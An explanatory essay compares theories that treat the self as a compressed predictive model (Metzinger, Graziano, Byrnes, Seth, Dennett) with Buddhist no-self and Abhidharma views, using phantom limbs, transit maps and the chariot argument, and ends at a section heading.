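# The Self as a Compressed Predictive Model, Compared with Buddhist No-Self and Emptiness

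## What it means to call the self a model

A self-model is a system's representation of its own body, attention, decisions or history, which it uses to predict and control what it does. Many philosophers and neuroscientists hold that what people ordinarily call the self is such a model. They think the brain keeps this simplified and partly wrong picture of the human organism because it is useful. Buddhist philosophers in India reached related conclusions many centuries earlier, through analysis and meditation. They denied that body and mind have a lasting owner, but disagreed about what, if anything, remains without one. The two literatures share words such as "self", "illusion" and "construction" but often use them differently, so comparing the views requires defining these terms first.

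### A limb that is no longer there

Most people who lose an arm or a leg feel at some point afterwards as if it were still there. *A systematic literature review to explore lived experiences with phantom limb phenomenon* (Alabdullah, Alyazidi et al., 2025) cites an earlier review's estimate that 76 to 87% of amputees experience this in their lifetime. The phantom may ache or feel squeezed into a tight shoe, and some people can move it.

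Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, followed three adults through a planned amputation. They scanned each participant's brain twice before the operation and several times after it, in one case up to five years later. The participants tapped single fingers on cue, using their phantom fingers after the amputation. All three reported vivid phantoms whose fingers they could move at will. The primary somatosensory cortex, which holds a detailed map of the body, hardly changed. A computer classifier trained on the scans from before the operation could still identify movements of individual phantom fingers, with about 90% accuracy in two participants and 67% in the one scanned after five years. Many neuroscientists had expected the neighbouring lip area to spread into the hand area after amputation, but it did not. The sample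 was small, and some measures of how distinctly each finger showed up did fall slightly. But the study compared each person's brain before and after amputation, whereas earlier human studies had compared amputees with other people. Schone and colleagues conclude that the region supports a resilient "model" of the body.

*Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (Metzinger, 2008) defines a representation as a state with a content, which means that it is about something, and it often serves as a stand-in for that thing. A model is an organised set of representations in which relations among the parts stand in for relations among the parts of what it represents. An error is a content that does not fit its object. An amputee's phantom hand is an error because there is no hand. Picturing where a hand will be in a second's time is not an error, because that content concerns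 a possibility. Knowing that the arm is gone does not stop the amputee from feeling the hand, so a self-model can be wrong even when its user's beliefs are right.

Other evidence can change the feeling, though. Metzinger retells the case of Philip, a patient of the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, whose phantom left arm had been frozen for years. Ramachandran placed a mirror so that Philip saw the reflection of his right hand where his left would have been, and asked him to move both. Philip felt his missing elbow and wrist move, but when he closed his eyes, the arm felt frozen again. Another patient, a woman known as AZ, was born without forearms or lower legs, yet for as long as she could remember she had felt forearms with fingers and legs with feet. She briefly lost awareness of them when an object occupied their place or when she saw herself in a mirror. Metzinger counts this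 too as misrepresentation, since the limbs never existed. Her model cannot be a memory of lost limbs, and he leaves open whether it is innate or came from watching other people.

### Predictions and errors

Suppose a passenger boards a northbound Victoria line train at Victoria station in London and dozes off. She wakes at a platform and sees only the last word of the station sign, "Park". The station could be Green Park or Finsbury Park. Green Park is the next stop after Victoria, and she thinks she slept for only a minute, so she decides she is at Green Park.

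She has used a generative model: a model that predicts incoming signals from assumed causes. Here the possible causes are the stations and the signal is the sign. To get from the signal back to its cause she combines two things, how well each station would explain the sign and how likely each was before she looked. Bayes' rule puts this in symbols:

p(cause | signal) ∝ p(signal | cause) × p(cause)

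The bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the next sign reads "Seven Sisters" when she expected "Oxford Circus", the mismatch is a prediction error, and she concludes that the earlier stop was Finsbury Park after all.

How much an error should count depends on how reliable the signal is. A clear sign should move her more than a mumbled announcement. In predictive processing this reliability goes by the name of precision, and in the simplest case the arithmetic is short:

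new estimate = old estimate + w × (signal − old estimate)

where w is the precision of the signal divided by the summed precision of signal and old estimate. Say a brain's standing estimate puts the left hand 10 centimetres from the body's midline, and vision puts it at 16. If the two are equally precise, w is one half and the new estimate is 13. If vision is four times as precise, w is 0.8 and the estimate moves to 14.8.

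Predictive processing is the theory that brains perceive and act by constantly reducing prediction errors at many levels at once. Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, stress that an organism can reduce an error either by revising its estimate or by acting so that the signal comes to match it. Acting matters, for example, when blood sugar falls below the expected level. A more accurate estimate of the shortage does not help for long, so the body has to burn fat or the animal has to find food. On this account, a brain models its own body primarily to keep that body within the limits of survival. Wiese and Metzinger also note that supporters of the theory disagree about some questions, including whether these estimates are representations in a strong sense and whether a brain is really cut off from everything but its own signals.

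Metzinger proposes that the brain keeps issuing and monitoring commands to the missing arm, and that no feedback arrives from the arm to contradict them. On this theory, the phantom may persist because the brain receives no error signal from the arm that could correct its model. This is only part of an explanation, because patients can see that the arm is missing, and for most of them seeing this does not dispel the phantom.

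### What a transit map leaves out

Compression replaces a long description with a shorter one. It is lossy when the original can't be rebuilt from the short version. The London Underground map is an example. Harry Beck, who sketched the design in 1931, ran every line horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees, enlarged the crowded centre, and left out everything on the surface except the Thames. Guo (2010) estimates in *Mind the Map!* that the map captures only about four per cent of the variation in the stations' real spatial relations. For example, the track between Paddington and Notting Hill Gate runs north to south, but the map shows it running east to west. The map keeps the order of the stations and the places to change trains, which is nearly all a passenger needs to make a journey.

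The distortions do mislead passengers. Guo modelled 18,894 journeys for which passengers had a choice of routes. Making a route 10% longer on the map lowered the chance that a passenger would take it by about 0.4%, while making the actual ride 10% longer lowered it by about 0.2%. The map still had the larger effect among people who rode at least five days a week, but the difference was smaller. Guo infers that passengers trust the map more than their own experience. Both effects are small, and "trust" may be too strong a word, but experience evidently does not eliminate the effect of the distortion. The distortions also affect how people picture the city. *Do you believe in transit schematic maps?* describes a study in which residents of the Paris, London and Berlin regions drew sketch maps that resembled the transit diagram more than the geography.

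The comparison between the self and a map fails in one respect. Someone reading a map can look up and check it against the street, but nobody inside the head reads the self-model. The organism that uses the model is also the thing the model represents.

### Four things called the self

Arguments about whether "the self" exists often go wrong because the word covers at least four things.

1. The living organism: the animal that eats, heals, sleeps and dies.
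2. The felt owner of experience: the one to whom a pain seems to belong, and who seems to look out from behind the eyes.
3. The agent who decides: the one who seems to start an action and could have held back.
4. The person with a history: the bearer of a name, who went to a certain school and owes a certain debt.

Illness can disrupt a person's self-model while leaving the organism intact. Metzinger lists conditions in which people experience their own thoughts as not theirs, and others in which they no longer feel that their deliberate acts are their own.

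A theory can also deny one of them and keep others. Metzinger writes that "No such things as selves exist in the world", and in the same chapter he speaks of "the biological organism, which you are". These statements are consistent because he denies a separate inner thing that owns experience, but keeps the organism and the experience of being someone. A theory can deny the agent in a similar way. Steven Byrnes's series *Intuitive Self-Models* uses "Active Self" for the entity that people intuitively picture as the cause of their free choices. Byrnes argues that this picture has little to do with how motivation works in the brain, but he does not conclude that brains make no decisions. As for the person with a history, one can deny that a single thing lasts from childhood to old age and still hold that the later events grew out of the earlier ones and that the debt is still due.

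The organism is harder to give up, because without it the self-model would have nothing to represent or control. Only someone willing to question whether anything exists independently of the mind can do without it.

### Constructed, false, illusory, arbitrary

Something is constructed if a process of modelling, conceiving or self-organising produced it. That alone does not make it false. A country's average household size is a construction, since no household contains 2.4 people, but a statement of it can be exactly true. Something is illusory if it appears different from how it is, which can happen without any false belief, as the amputee's case shows. Something is arbitrary if only the modeller's choice settled it. Driving on the left is close to arbitrary, since a country could just as well have picked the right, but it is neither false nor an illusion.

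A construction can be non-arbitrary in a weak or a strong sense, and much of the disagreement in this field depends on how strong a claim someone is making.

The weakest claim is that the world constrains a model, so some versions fail in use, though many different ones work. A transit map can have many different layouts and still guide passengers, but one that shows a nonexistent interchange will strand them.

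A stronger claim is that the goal determines the model. Someone who wants only to know where to change trains needs the order of the stations and the connections, and any good map for that purpose will agree on them. A different goal calls for a different map. New York's transit authority introduced a diagram in 1972 and withdrew it in 1979 over concerns that it did not reflect the streets above, according to Mass Transit's *NY MTA releases new NYC subway map recalling iconic 1972 Vignelli design* (2025). In 2025 the authority went back to a diagram because straight lines are easier for the eye to follow and better suited to screens (MTA, 2025). Both decisions came from a change in how much weight the designers gave to walking and to reading, and the trains did not force either one.

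The strongest claim is that a model is the same for every modeller, whatever the modeller wants and however it is built. Arithmetic is the usual candidate, since anyone who can count and divide will find that seven is prime. Applied to the self, the claim means that every adequate description of a human being must contain a self, even a description by a creature with quite different interests. A person can hold that the world constrains selves, or even that an organism's goals fix them, without accepting this claim.

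### The Buddhist terms

The Buddha was active around 450 BCE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha* (2011), and his teachings survive in collections of discourses called the Nikāyas or Āgamas. His followers passed these on from memory for some centuries before writing them down. The philosophers most relevant here came much later. Nāgārjuna, who founded the Madhyamaka school, lived around 150 to 250 CE. Vasubandhu wrote in the fourth or fifth century, Dharmakīrti in the sixth or seventh, and Candrakīrti, who commented on Nāgārjuna, in the seventh. All these dates are rough.

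The discourses divide a person into five aggregates, or kinds of process: the body; feeling, meaning pleasant, painful or neutral tone; perception, which recognises and labels things; the formations, such as intentions and habits; and consciousness. The doctrine of no-self (*anattā* in Pali, *anātman* in Sanskrit) denies that these have a lasting, independent owner. Of the four senses above, it rejects the felt owner and any agent separate from the processes, but not the person of everyday speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha (c. 500s B.C.E.)* describes the doctrine as compatible with a conventional self made up of the five impermanent aggregates.

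Interpreters have long disagreed about how far the Buddha's denial of the self goes. He says of each aggregate that it is not the self, and some modern interpreters, including Miri Albahari, point out that this does not rule out a self that no one could observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that all the classical Indian schools, Buddhist and non-Buddhist, took him to have denied the self altogether.

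Later Buddhists distinguished two kinds of truth. Conventional truth is what holds in successful everyday practice, such as "the chariot is at the gate". Ultimate truth is what survives analysis of how things finally are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chariot does not survive this analysis because it is a whole that people treat as one thing to suit their interests and their limited powers of thought. Whether anything does survive depends on whether anything has intrinsic nature (*svabhāva*), which is what a thing would be by itself, independently of causes, parts and concepts. Emptiness is the absence of intrinsic nature. An empty thing can still exist and have effects. For example, a debt can ruin someone even though it depends entirely on people and their agreements.

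### The question and four answers

In what sense can a self be constructed and yet not arbitrary?

Metzinger and other self-model theorists hold that the self is the content of a compressed model, and that what the model includes depends on what is needed to predict and control an organism. One such theory is the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, on which the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. The Buddhist Abhidharma tradition lists the elementary processes of body and mind and holds that only these are ultimately real, while a person is a useful concept that people apply to them. Nāgārjuna and his Madhyamaka successors deny that even these processes have intrinsic nature, so whatever keeps the concept of a person from being arbitrary must itself lie within conventional truth. A fourth group of philosophers accepts that selves are constructed but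 still considers them real. They argue that a living system makes and maintains a self, which exists much as a city built by people exists.

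## The view that the self is a compressed predictive model

Metzinger, Graziano, Byrnes and the others who hold this view disagree about what the self-model represents, but they share an argument that goes roughly as follows.

1. An agent's own body, attention and choices cause many of the signals it receives. If a light keeps vanishing, the bulb may be loose, or the person watching it may be blinking. The philosophers Hohwy and Michael, in *Why should any body have a self?*, also mention a chair that creaks because the person sitting on it has put on weight.
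2. An agent that predicts its signals will therefore do better with a model of itself. Byrnes compares someone who only watches the world with someone who acts in it. The watcher can learn that cars turn up on streets, and needs nothing more to predict when cars will come to mind. For the one who acts, the thought of a car may also come up because she feels like going for a drive, and only a model of her own mind can anticipate that.
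3. A full model would cost too much. Graziano (2016), in *Consciousness Engineered*, describes a trade-off between accuracy and processing resources. An apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light, for instance, and the brain reduces it to a colour.
4. The agent keeps the simplified model because it predicts and controls well enough.
5. The agent cannot step outside the model to check it, so it takes the simplifications for facts about itself.

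Most of this also applies to how a brain models the weather, as Hohwy and Michael accept. On their account, the body is one cause among many, and a brain represents it for the same reason that it represents the seasons. Something further has to make a model a model of oneself. Wotton's master's thesis, *The Philosopher and the Beetle* (2024), separates two ways of representing oneself, using a story from the philosopher John Perry. Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had a true belief about the messy shopper all along, but it could not make him blush or clean up until he connected it to the information that guides his own movements. A self-model needs that connection, though it need not be sophisticated. Wotton argues that, on the standard predictive-processing account of attention,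 even a beetle that can attend represents itself as an agent. He finds this surprising enough to list rejecting that account among the possible responses.

The most philosophically important claim in this view is that agents mistake the simplifications for facts. People often use simplified models without making this mistake. Passengers know, for example, that the Victoria line is light blue only on the Tube map. Metzinger has the most developed account of why the self-model is different.

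### Why the model does not feel like a model

In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) calls the conscious part of the self-model the "phenomenal self-model". It includes a person's current bodily sensations, her emotional state and the thoughts she is aware of having. Anything she can currently attend to as part of herself belongs to it.

A representation is transparent, in Metzinger's sense, to the extent that attention cannot reach the earlier stages of processing that produced it. Someone holding a sheet of paper cannot attend to the steps by which her visual system arrived at what she sees, so she seems to be in direct contact with the paper, much as people look through a clean window without noticing the glass. Seeing is nearly always transparent, while thinking usually is not, since people can tell that a thought is only a thought and might be wrong. Emotions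 fall in between. In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows she is dreaming, and almost everything around her appears as a product of her own mind, but Metzinger observes that she herself still seems entirely real.

He suggests that evolution might favour transparency because it saves processing and keeps an animal from losing contact with its surroundings while exploring its inner workings. Neither advantage requires the self-model to be accurate.

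Metzinger argues that a transparent self-model is enough to give an already conscious system the experience of being someone. The organism cannot attend to the fact that its picture of itself is a picture, so it experiences itself as simply being there. He describes human beings as "systems that constantly confuse themselves with the content" of this model. He also uses this account to answer the objection that an illusion needs somebody to be fooled, replying that the organism misunderstands itself and can do so without having a self inside it.

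### From "content of a model" to "no self"

Metzinger concludes that selves do not exist, but this does not follow merely from the self being the content of a model. When a person sees a sheet of paper, the paper is also the content of a transparent model, yet Metzinger does not conclude that there is no paper. He writes that when the representation is reliable, the person looks through it at the paper itself.

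He therefore adds further premises. The self he rejects is something that could exist by itself, has an unchanging core and cannot be divided. Nothing in his account of human beings fits that description. An organism grows, decays and depends on its surroundings, and a self-model is a changing process in a brain. He adds that science and philosophy can explain everything they need to without the notion of such a self.

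The transparent self-model is meant to explain why people believe in such a self anyway. A person with this kind of model would feel like a lasting, indivisible thing whether or not she was one, so the feeling is poor evidence, though this does not show that it is mistaken. The case against a substantial self therefore has to rest on the lack of other evidence for it and on the success of explanations that leave it out.

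The conclusion also depends on a demanding definition of "self." If the word meant only an organism that represents itself and acts on that representation, Metzinger's theory would describe what selves are.

Metzinger has since raised a doubt that bears on this definition. He and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke had described the simplest form of selfhood as the transparent experience of being located at some place and time. In the interview *Splendor and misery of self-models* (Metzinger, Limanowski and Millière, 2018), he says that nobody can confirm by introspection what this simplest form is like. He compares the attempt to opening a refrigerator to check whether its light is off, which turns the light on. Looking inward similarly adds a sense of someone directing the search. He infers that reports about the innermost core of the self are highly dubious. If he is right, that includes reports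 that it feels simple and unchanging, which are part of why his definition seems like the natural one.

### Attention and its caricature

Graziano more specifically identifies attention as the process the brain is modelling. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) describes attention as a competition among signals. When someone attends to an apple on a cluttered table, the signals for the apple suppress those for the plate and the wall, and so have more influence on what she remembers and does next.

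Graziano and Webb compare the control of attention with the control of the body. To guide an arm, the brain relies on a body schema, a simplified model of where the limbs are and how they move. When the schema is wrong about where the arm is, the reach misses. The schema can also expand to include things a person wears, as it did in women who learned to avoid knocking the feathers on their hats. Engineers have found that a controller works better if it contains a model of the thing it controls, and attention is complicated enough to need such a model. Graziano and Webb therefore propose that the brain has an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention. They predict that attention without awareness is possible but harder to control.

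This schema leaves out the electrical pulses of nerve cells, the way active cells suppress their neighbours, and the competition itself. A brain does not need these details to direct its attention, just as nobody needs to know muscle chemistry to pick up a cup. The schema keeps only a rough picture of something inside a person that takes hold of an object and lets her act on it.

Graziano illustrates the result with an imaginary robot that answers questions from its internal models. With a model of an apple, it can report that the apple is red and round. With a model of itself, it can describe its height and say that it grew up in Buffalo, but it still can't answer a question about its mental relationship to the apple. Once it also has a model of its attention, it reports a mental possession of the apple and, if asked, says that this possession has no physical properties. For Graziano, then,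 a model of one's body and biography is not enough to make one claim to be aware of anything.

Brains presumably model their decisions and memories too, but *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) argues that awareness is a model of attention in particular, because people can be equally aware whether or not they are deciding or remembering something, but are seldom aware of what they do not attend to. Attention and awareness also have similar features. Each has a target, comes in degrees, and can be directed at a thought as well as a sight. This makes attention a good candidate for what the model represents, but it does not rule out other explanations. Awareness would also track attention closely if attention simply caused it.

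In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) suggests that "caricature" describes consciousness better than "illusion". He imagines a photograph of a house copied so many times that only a smudge is left. The photograph was of a real house, though it would be a mistake to look for a flat, smudgy, three-inch one. He thinks most people take "illusion" to imply that the picture is fake, whereas "caricature" implies a distorted but useful picture of something real. He applies this to both experience and the self. He and his colleagues write that there is someone home, who is "slightly misled about his or her exact nature".

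### How learning could produce an agent

Byrnes, who draws on Graziano's work, asks how an ordinary learning process could arrive at such concepts. He supposes that the cortex builds generative models of whatever it has to predict, including its own activity. One regularity in that activity is that the cortex can deal with only one thing at a time. A person can't, for example, read health insurance documents and ponder the meaning of life at the same moment. The cortex learns to represent this limit as a container called "awareness", which can hold any thought, but only one at a time. Thinking about an apple therefore differs from thinking that an apple is on one's mind, because only the second thought involves the container.

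Byrnes considers the concept of a stream of consciousness fairly faithful to the underlying algorithm. He says the same of the common idea that whatever passes through awareness goes into a memory store, at least for a while. But the concept of a stream fails at very short timescales. In Byrnes's example, a speaker takes 0.4 seconds to say "smile". Several words are still possible after 0.15 seconds, and the listener's cortex settles on "smile" by about 0.3. A moment later, she remembers having heard "smile" from its first sound. Her cortex's activity at each instant differs from its later account of what happened, but the concept of a stream treats the two as one history. So there is no single answer to what she was experiencing at 0.1 seconds. Over several seconds, the two histories match closely enough that the error doesn't matter.

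He judges the Active Self more harshly. This is the imagined maker of free choices, which he called "the homunculus" in the first version of the post. He traces this idea to how people learn about animals. A rock soon stops being surprising. Television static never becomes predictable in detail, but people stop paying attention to the individual specks. A live mouse keeps doing things that are both interesting and hard to predict, and people come to treat this surprisingness as a property of the mouse, a kind of vital force. When its unpredictable movements reliably lead to the same result, they say the mouse wants that result.

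People then find the same pattern in their own minds. Someone who likes the idea of a cup of coffee thinks of ways to get one. She can't predict what these ideas will be, but she usually ends up with coffee. Her brain explains this by assuming there is something inside her that wants and decides. If the thought of standing up appeals to her and leads straight to standing up, she says she did it on purpose. If she scratches an itch she has been trying to ignore, she blames an urge, although in Byrnes's view the same brain produced both actions.

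The distinction is still useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* gives the example of a person whose arm moves during a seizure. She can say that she did not choose to move it, and everyone understands her, although it would take a neuroscientist to explain fully how this differs from a chosen movement.

Byrnes argues that nothing in the brain matches the vital force, meaning unpredictability that belongs to the Active Self and has no cause. A complicated clockwork machine can surprise people because they do not understand its gears. He adds that many of people's other ideas about themselves are accurate.

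Byrnes argues mainly from what a predictive learner would do, using everyday examples, and cites few experiments. Some of his evidence is thin. To show that people need not feel the Active Self in their heads, he quotes a 1979 book by the theatre teacher Keith Johnstone, who wrote that the Greeks and Romans located it in the chest and the Japanese below the navel. When Byrnes checked, he found support in the Roman poet Lucretius and in the Japanese idea of *hara*, but he found no trace of another people on Johnstone's list.

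### Hidden causes and living bodies

Metzinger and Byrnes use simplification to help explain why people are wrong about themselves, but Hohwy and Michael think it also helps people understand themselves accurately. They observe that a brain predicts rain better if it also represents the seasons, which affect rain and change more slowly. Behaviour has hidden causes of this kind too. Someone who keeps leaving parties early may be growing introverted or depressed, or the parties may have got worse. Over time, her model of herself comes to include traits, desires and habits that work on different timescales, such as a daily craving for ice cream and a wish to lose weight that is strongest in January. One summer day without ice cream should not change the model, because it is probably a coincidence. Leaving out such noise makes the model more accurate, as long as it keeps the real patterns.

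Hohwy and Michael identify the self with these causes, but they also count the model of them as part of the self because it affects what a person does. Someone who thinks of herself as shy may stay at home for that reason. This raises the question of how a model can be accurate if it is part of what it represents. They reply that children learn from infancy to understand other people as agents of various kinds, and then adjust their own behaviour to fit those models. A self-model can thus become accurate partly by changing the person.

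This makes the self real but leaves its boundary unclear. An underactive thyroid is also a hidden internal cause of how someone feels and acts, but few people would call it part of who they are.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also thinks that a brain models its body mainly to keep it alive. He argues that this is why people usually feel well, tired or anxious rather than experiencing their internal organs as objects with a shape and a position. An essay on DailyGood arranges the ways of experiencing oneself in a hierarchy that begins with the physical body. Seth calls perception a "controlled hallucination", and the same kind of guesswork that lets a person see a red coffee mug also gives her the feeling of being a body.

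To regulate the body, the brain must hold some predictions steady. When body temperature falls, it must keep predicting about 37 degrees and act to restore that temperature. Seth suggests that such predictions help explain why people feel like the same person from one day to the next. On that view, the feeling of sameness reflects the real stability of a regulated body, but does not support the idea of an unchanging owner.

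### A centre of narrative gravity

*The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (Dennett, 1992) compares the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is useful for predicting when the chair will tip over, but it has no mass or colour, and no physical property except its position. If someone sticks chewing gum on the handle of a jug, the jug's centre of gravity shifts without passing through the points in between. Even if a machine's centre of gravity always coincided with one particular iron atom, it would be a mistake to say that it was that atom. Dennett calls a centre of gravity a "theorist's fiction", though a useful one in physics. He thinks a self is a similar abstraction, which people use to make sense of what a human being does and says, and that looking for it in the brain is the same kind of mistake as looking for an atom that is the chair's centre of gravity.

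Dennett argues that a fictional self can exist without a real self to invent it. He imagines a machine, then hypothetical, that writes novels without being conscious and prints the life story of someone called Gilbert. Once he gives the machine wheels and a camera, the story begins to match its travels. If somebody hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon reports being hit by someone matching the attacker's description. Readers can follow Gilbert's life and predict what will happen to him, although no self wrote the story.

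Fictional characters are also incomplete. Arthur Conan Doyle never settled whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, so there is no fact about it. Dennett thinks selves are partly like this, and that people make theirs more definite by reinterpreting their pasts.

The comparison with physics weakens here, because a chair's distribution of mass fixes its centre of gravity, while two careful biographers can know all the same facts about a woman and still disagree about what unified her life. In *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, Sebo (2013) argues that Dennett realised only part of the analogy's potential. Sebo proposes a centre of psychological rather than narrative gravity, so that the self can be simple and still help to explain things. This gives a single answer only if a person's psychology has one centre.

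### The same evening, modelled five ways

Suppose a man leaves a party early. Hohwy and Michael would look for the self in the growing introversion that explains this and many similar evenings. For Seth, the most basic part of the self is how the man's tired body felt as it neared its limits. Graziano would point to the brain's record of the man's attention drifting from the conversation to the clock, and Byrnes to the "I" that seemed to decide to leave. Dennett would look at the story the man tells on the way home, in which he may be someone who has never liked parties.

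These accounts can all be true, since one brain could keep several models. Metzinger's phenomenal self-model includes bodily feeling, emotion and thought. But each account describes a different kind of error. The man may be wrong about why he left, about whether something uncaused inside him made the choice, or about whether he has always disliked parties. Being wrong about one of these does not imply being wrong about the others.

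### A wrong description or an empty name

If the self-model has a real target, one can say either that people describe a real self badly or that the word "self" names nothing. Self-model theorists disagree about this even when they agree on the psychology. The philosophers Letheby and Gerrans, for example, accept much of Hohwy and Michael's picture. According to a commentary in the *Symposium on Letheby and Gerrans, "Self unbound"*, both pairs think the self-model does many of the jobs people expect of a self, such as being a hidden cause of thought, emotion and behaviour. Hohwy and Michael say this is enough to make it a self, but Letheby and Gerrans disagree.

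The psychologist Susan Blackmore objects to Graziano's middle way in *But AST really is illusionism*. She thinks he and his colleagues weakened their position by using the word "consciousness" for both the brain's information processing and the mysterious essence that people believe they have. She would rather they had called the theory illusionist from the start. She quotes Graziano's admission that it is a kind of illusionism, but that saying so is "the kiss of death for a theory". He may therefore prefer the word "caricature" partly because of how audiences react, but the word also implies that there is something being depicted.

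Two episodes from astronomy help show the difference. Aristotle thought the sun was an unblemished body attached to a rotating transparent sphere. His account was badly wrong, but it was still about a real object. In the nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier posited another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. The irregularity was real, but there was no such planet, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's motion without it.

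Byrnes's Active Self is like Vulcan. People make real decisions, but they explain them by positing an uncaused decider that doesn't exist. The person with a history fits neither case very well. *Artifactual selves* (Dennett, 2016) compares the self to the Equator and to dollars, and calls it "not an illusion, but rather an abstraction". The Equator isn't a physical line on the sea, but a navigator can still be wrong about whether a ship has crossed it.

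It is harder to say whether the felt owner of experience corresponds to anything real. Graziano can point to attention, a real process that selects things and influences action much as the owner seems to. Metzinger can agree and reply that attention is something an organism does, and that describing a competition among signals does not answer a person who asks whose pain this is. They disagree about how much of the description of an owner can be false before the word "owner" stops applying. More facts about attention would not settle this, because both could accept them.

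## The Buddhist view that persons are useful concepts applied to real parts

Many Buddhist philosophers in India, following the Abhidharma tradition, held that "person" is a convenient name for a stream of bodily and mental events, each caused by earlier ones. They explained a pain as an event in this stream, without positing an owner. Their position starts from an argument in the early discourses.

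### Change and lack of control

In the *Anatta-lakkhana Sutta*, the discourse on not-self translated at Access to Insight, the Buddha tells five monks that none of the five aggregates is a person's self. If the body were her self, it would not cause her distress, and she could decide what it should be like. She can't, so it is not her self. The body is also impermanent, and what is impermanent is painful because it is bound to change, so she should not regard it as "mine" or "my self". He makes the same two arguments about feeling, perception, the formations and consciousness.

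The point about control assumes that a self would fully control whatever it consisted of. A woman can raise her arm when she likes, but she cannot decide not to age. Limiting the self to the part of her that does the controlling does not seem to solve this problem. That part would presumably be an intention, and people do not fully control their intentions either, just as Byrnes's coffee drinker cannot predict which ideas will occur to her.

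Albahari's reading of the discourses still allows for a self outside the aggregates, so the Abhidharma philosophers needed a further argument against one.

### The chariot

In Access to Insight's *Vajira Sutta*, the tempter Māra asks a nun named Vajirā who created "this being" and where it came from. She replies that there is no being to be found, only a heap of constructions. By convention, people speak of "a being" when the aggregates are present, just as they use the word "chariot" when certain parts are assembled.

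A later dialogue, the *Questions of King Milinda*, builds an argument around her verse. Oklahoma State University's *What is a Chariot?* reprints the passage in which the monk Nāgasena tells the king that "Nāgasena" is only a designation in common use, with no permanent individual behind it. The king asks who, in that case, wears the monk's robes, meditates or tells lies, and objects that if a man killed Nāgasena, there would be no murder. He then asks whether Nāgasena is his hair, his nails, his brain, any of the aggregates, all of them combined, or something else. Nāgasena says no each time, and the king concludes that the name is an empty sound.

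Nāgasena asks how the king travelled there, and the king says he came by chariot. But the king admits that the chariot is not the pole, the axle or the wheels, nor all the parts together, nor anything outside them. By his own reasoning, the word "chariot" is an empty sound. The king objects that the word applies because of the parts, and Nāgasena replies that his own name applies in the same way.

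The king does not equate the chariot with all its parts, probably because the same parts in a heap would not be a chariot, so the word also depends on their arrangement. Candrakīrti later used the example to argue that the parts have no more independent existence than the whole. Defenders of a real self object that an organism, unlike a chariot, puts itself together.

### What survives analysis

Vasubandhu turned the comparison into a test for what is ultimately real. Das (2023), in *Vasubandhu on the First Person*, explains that a thing fails if people can no longer apply its concept once they have broken it up or mentally set aside its qualities. A pot fails the test because nobody looks at its broken pieces and thinks "pot". Water is harder to break up, but if someone sets aside its liquidity, visible form and other qualities, nothing remains to think of as water. The things that pass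 are elements, such as particular instances of colour, heat or pain. They are more like properties than objects, and Vasubandhu held that each lasts only a moment.

A person fails the test because a person is a stream, which has parts and extends through time. Vasubandhu still holds that people who say "the pot exists" are telling the truth. As Das interprets him, such statements are conventionally true because they are useful to accept and indirectly reflect how the elements are. The concept of a person is therefore constructed but not arbitrary, because the elements and the causal connections among them constrain it.

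This view depends heavily on the list of elements, and Buddhists disagreed about what belonged on it. Stcherbatsky (1919), in *The Soul theory of the Buddhists*, counts 75 elements in one school's classification and 100 in another's. Vasubandhu himself thought two of the usual categories were empty. There may still be a correct list, but Buddhists did not all reach it by analysis alone.

Vasubandhu also argues against a self outside the aggregates. He says that people know things by perceiving or inferring them. For example, they cannot perceive their own faculty of sight, but they can infer it, because a blind man who faces an object and pays attention still sees nothing, so he must lack something that sighted people have. Vasubandhu knows of no observation that requires a self in this way. His argument shows only that there is no reason to believe in one.

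Vasubandhu's opponents argue that being conscious requires someone who is conscious, just as walking requires someone who walks, such as Devadatta (a standard man's name in examples). In Stcherbatsky's translation, Vasubandhu first asks what this Devadatta is. If he is a stream of aggregates, the example does not support a separate self. Elsewhere, Vasubandhu argues that grammar can suggest distinctions that do not exist. The sentence "a thing arises" has a subject and a verb, but there is no arising apart from the thing.

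### What "I" refers to

Das uses Vasubandhu's view of reference to explain how the "I" in "I am in pain" can refer to something even if there is no self, unlike "Santa Claus", which refers to nothing. On this view, a word refers to whatever normally causes competent speakers to apply it. People say "milk" when they notice a certain colour, smell, taste and texture, so the word refers to those qualities together. They say "I" when they are aware of their own bodies or thoughts, so it refers to a stream of aggregates, or to part of one. They can have many false beliefs about the stream and still refer to it.

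Vasubandhu can therefore treat the ordinary "I" as something real that people describe wrongly, as Aristotle did with the sun. He can also deny that a separate inner agent exists, just as astronomers now deny the existence of Vulcan, a planet once proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

Vasubandhu cites the fact that people say "I am thin" as evidence that "I" can refer to the body. His opponents reply that this is a figure of speech. Das compares it to "I am parked out the back", which is about the speaker's car. The opponents also ask why "I" could not refer to someone else's body. Vasubandhu answers that an "I"-thought picks out only the events to which it is causally connected, and that these belong to its own stream. But the causal connection has to be of the right kind. Das imagines a woman whose brain is wired so that she thinks "I am thin" whenever she sees a thin stranger. The stranger's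 body causes her thought, yet the thought is false if she is not thin herself.

Memory raises the same problem. A man tells a friend how he blew out the candles on his fifth birthday, and years later the friend seems to remember doing it himself. The party helped cause the friend's memory, even though the friend did not blow out the candles. Vasubandhu says that a person owns a memory, or a cow, only in the sense of having a certain causal relation to it. He still has to say which relation, without assuming that the person who had the experience is the person who remembers it. Part of the answer may be that "I"-thoughts refer to the body whose movements they directly guide, as the story of Perry and the torn sack of sugar suggests.

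### The Personalists' reply

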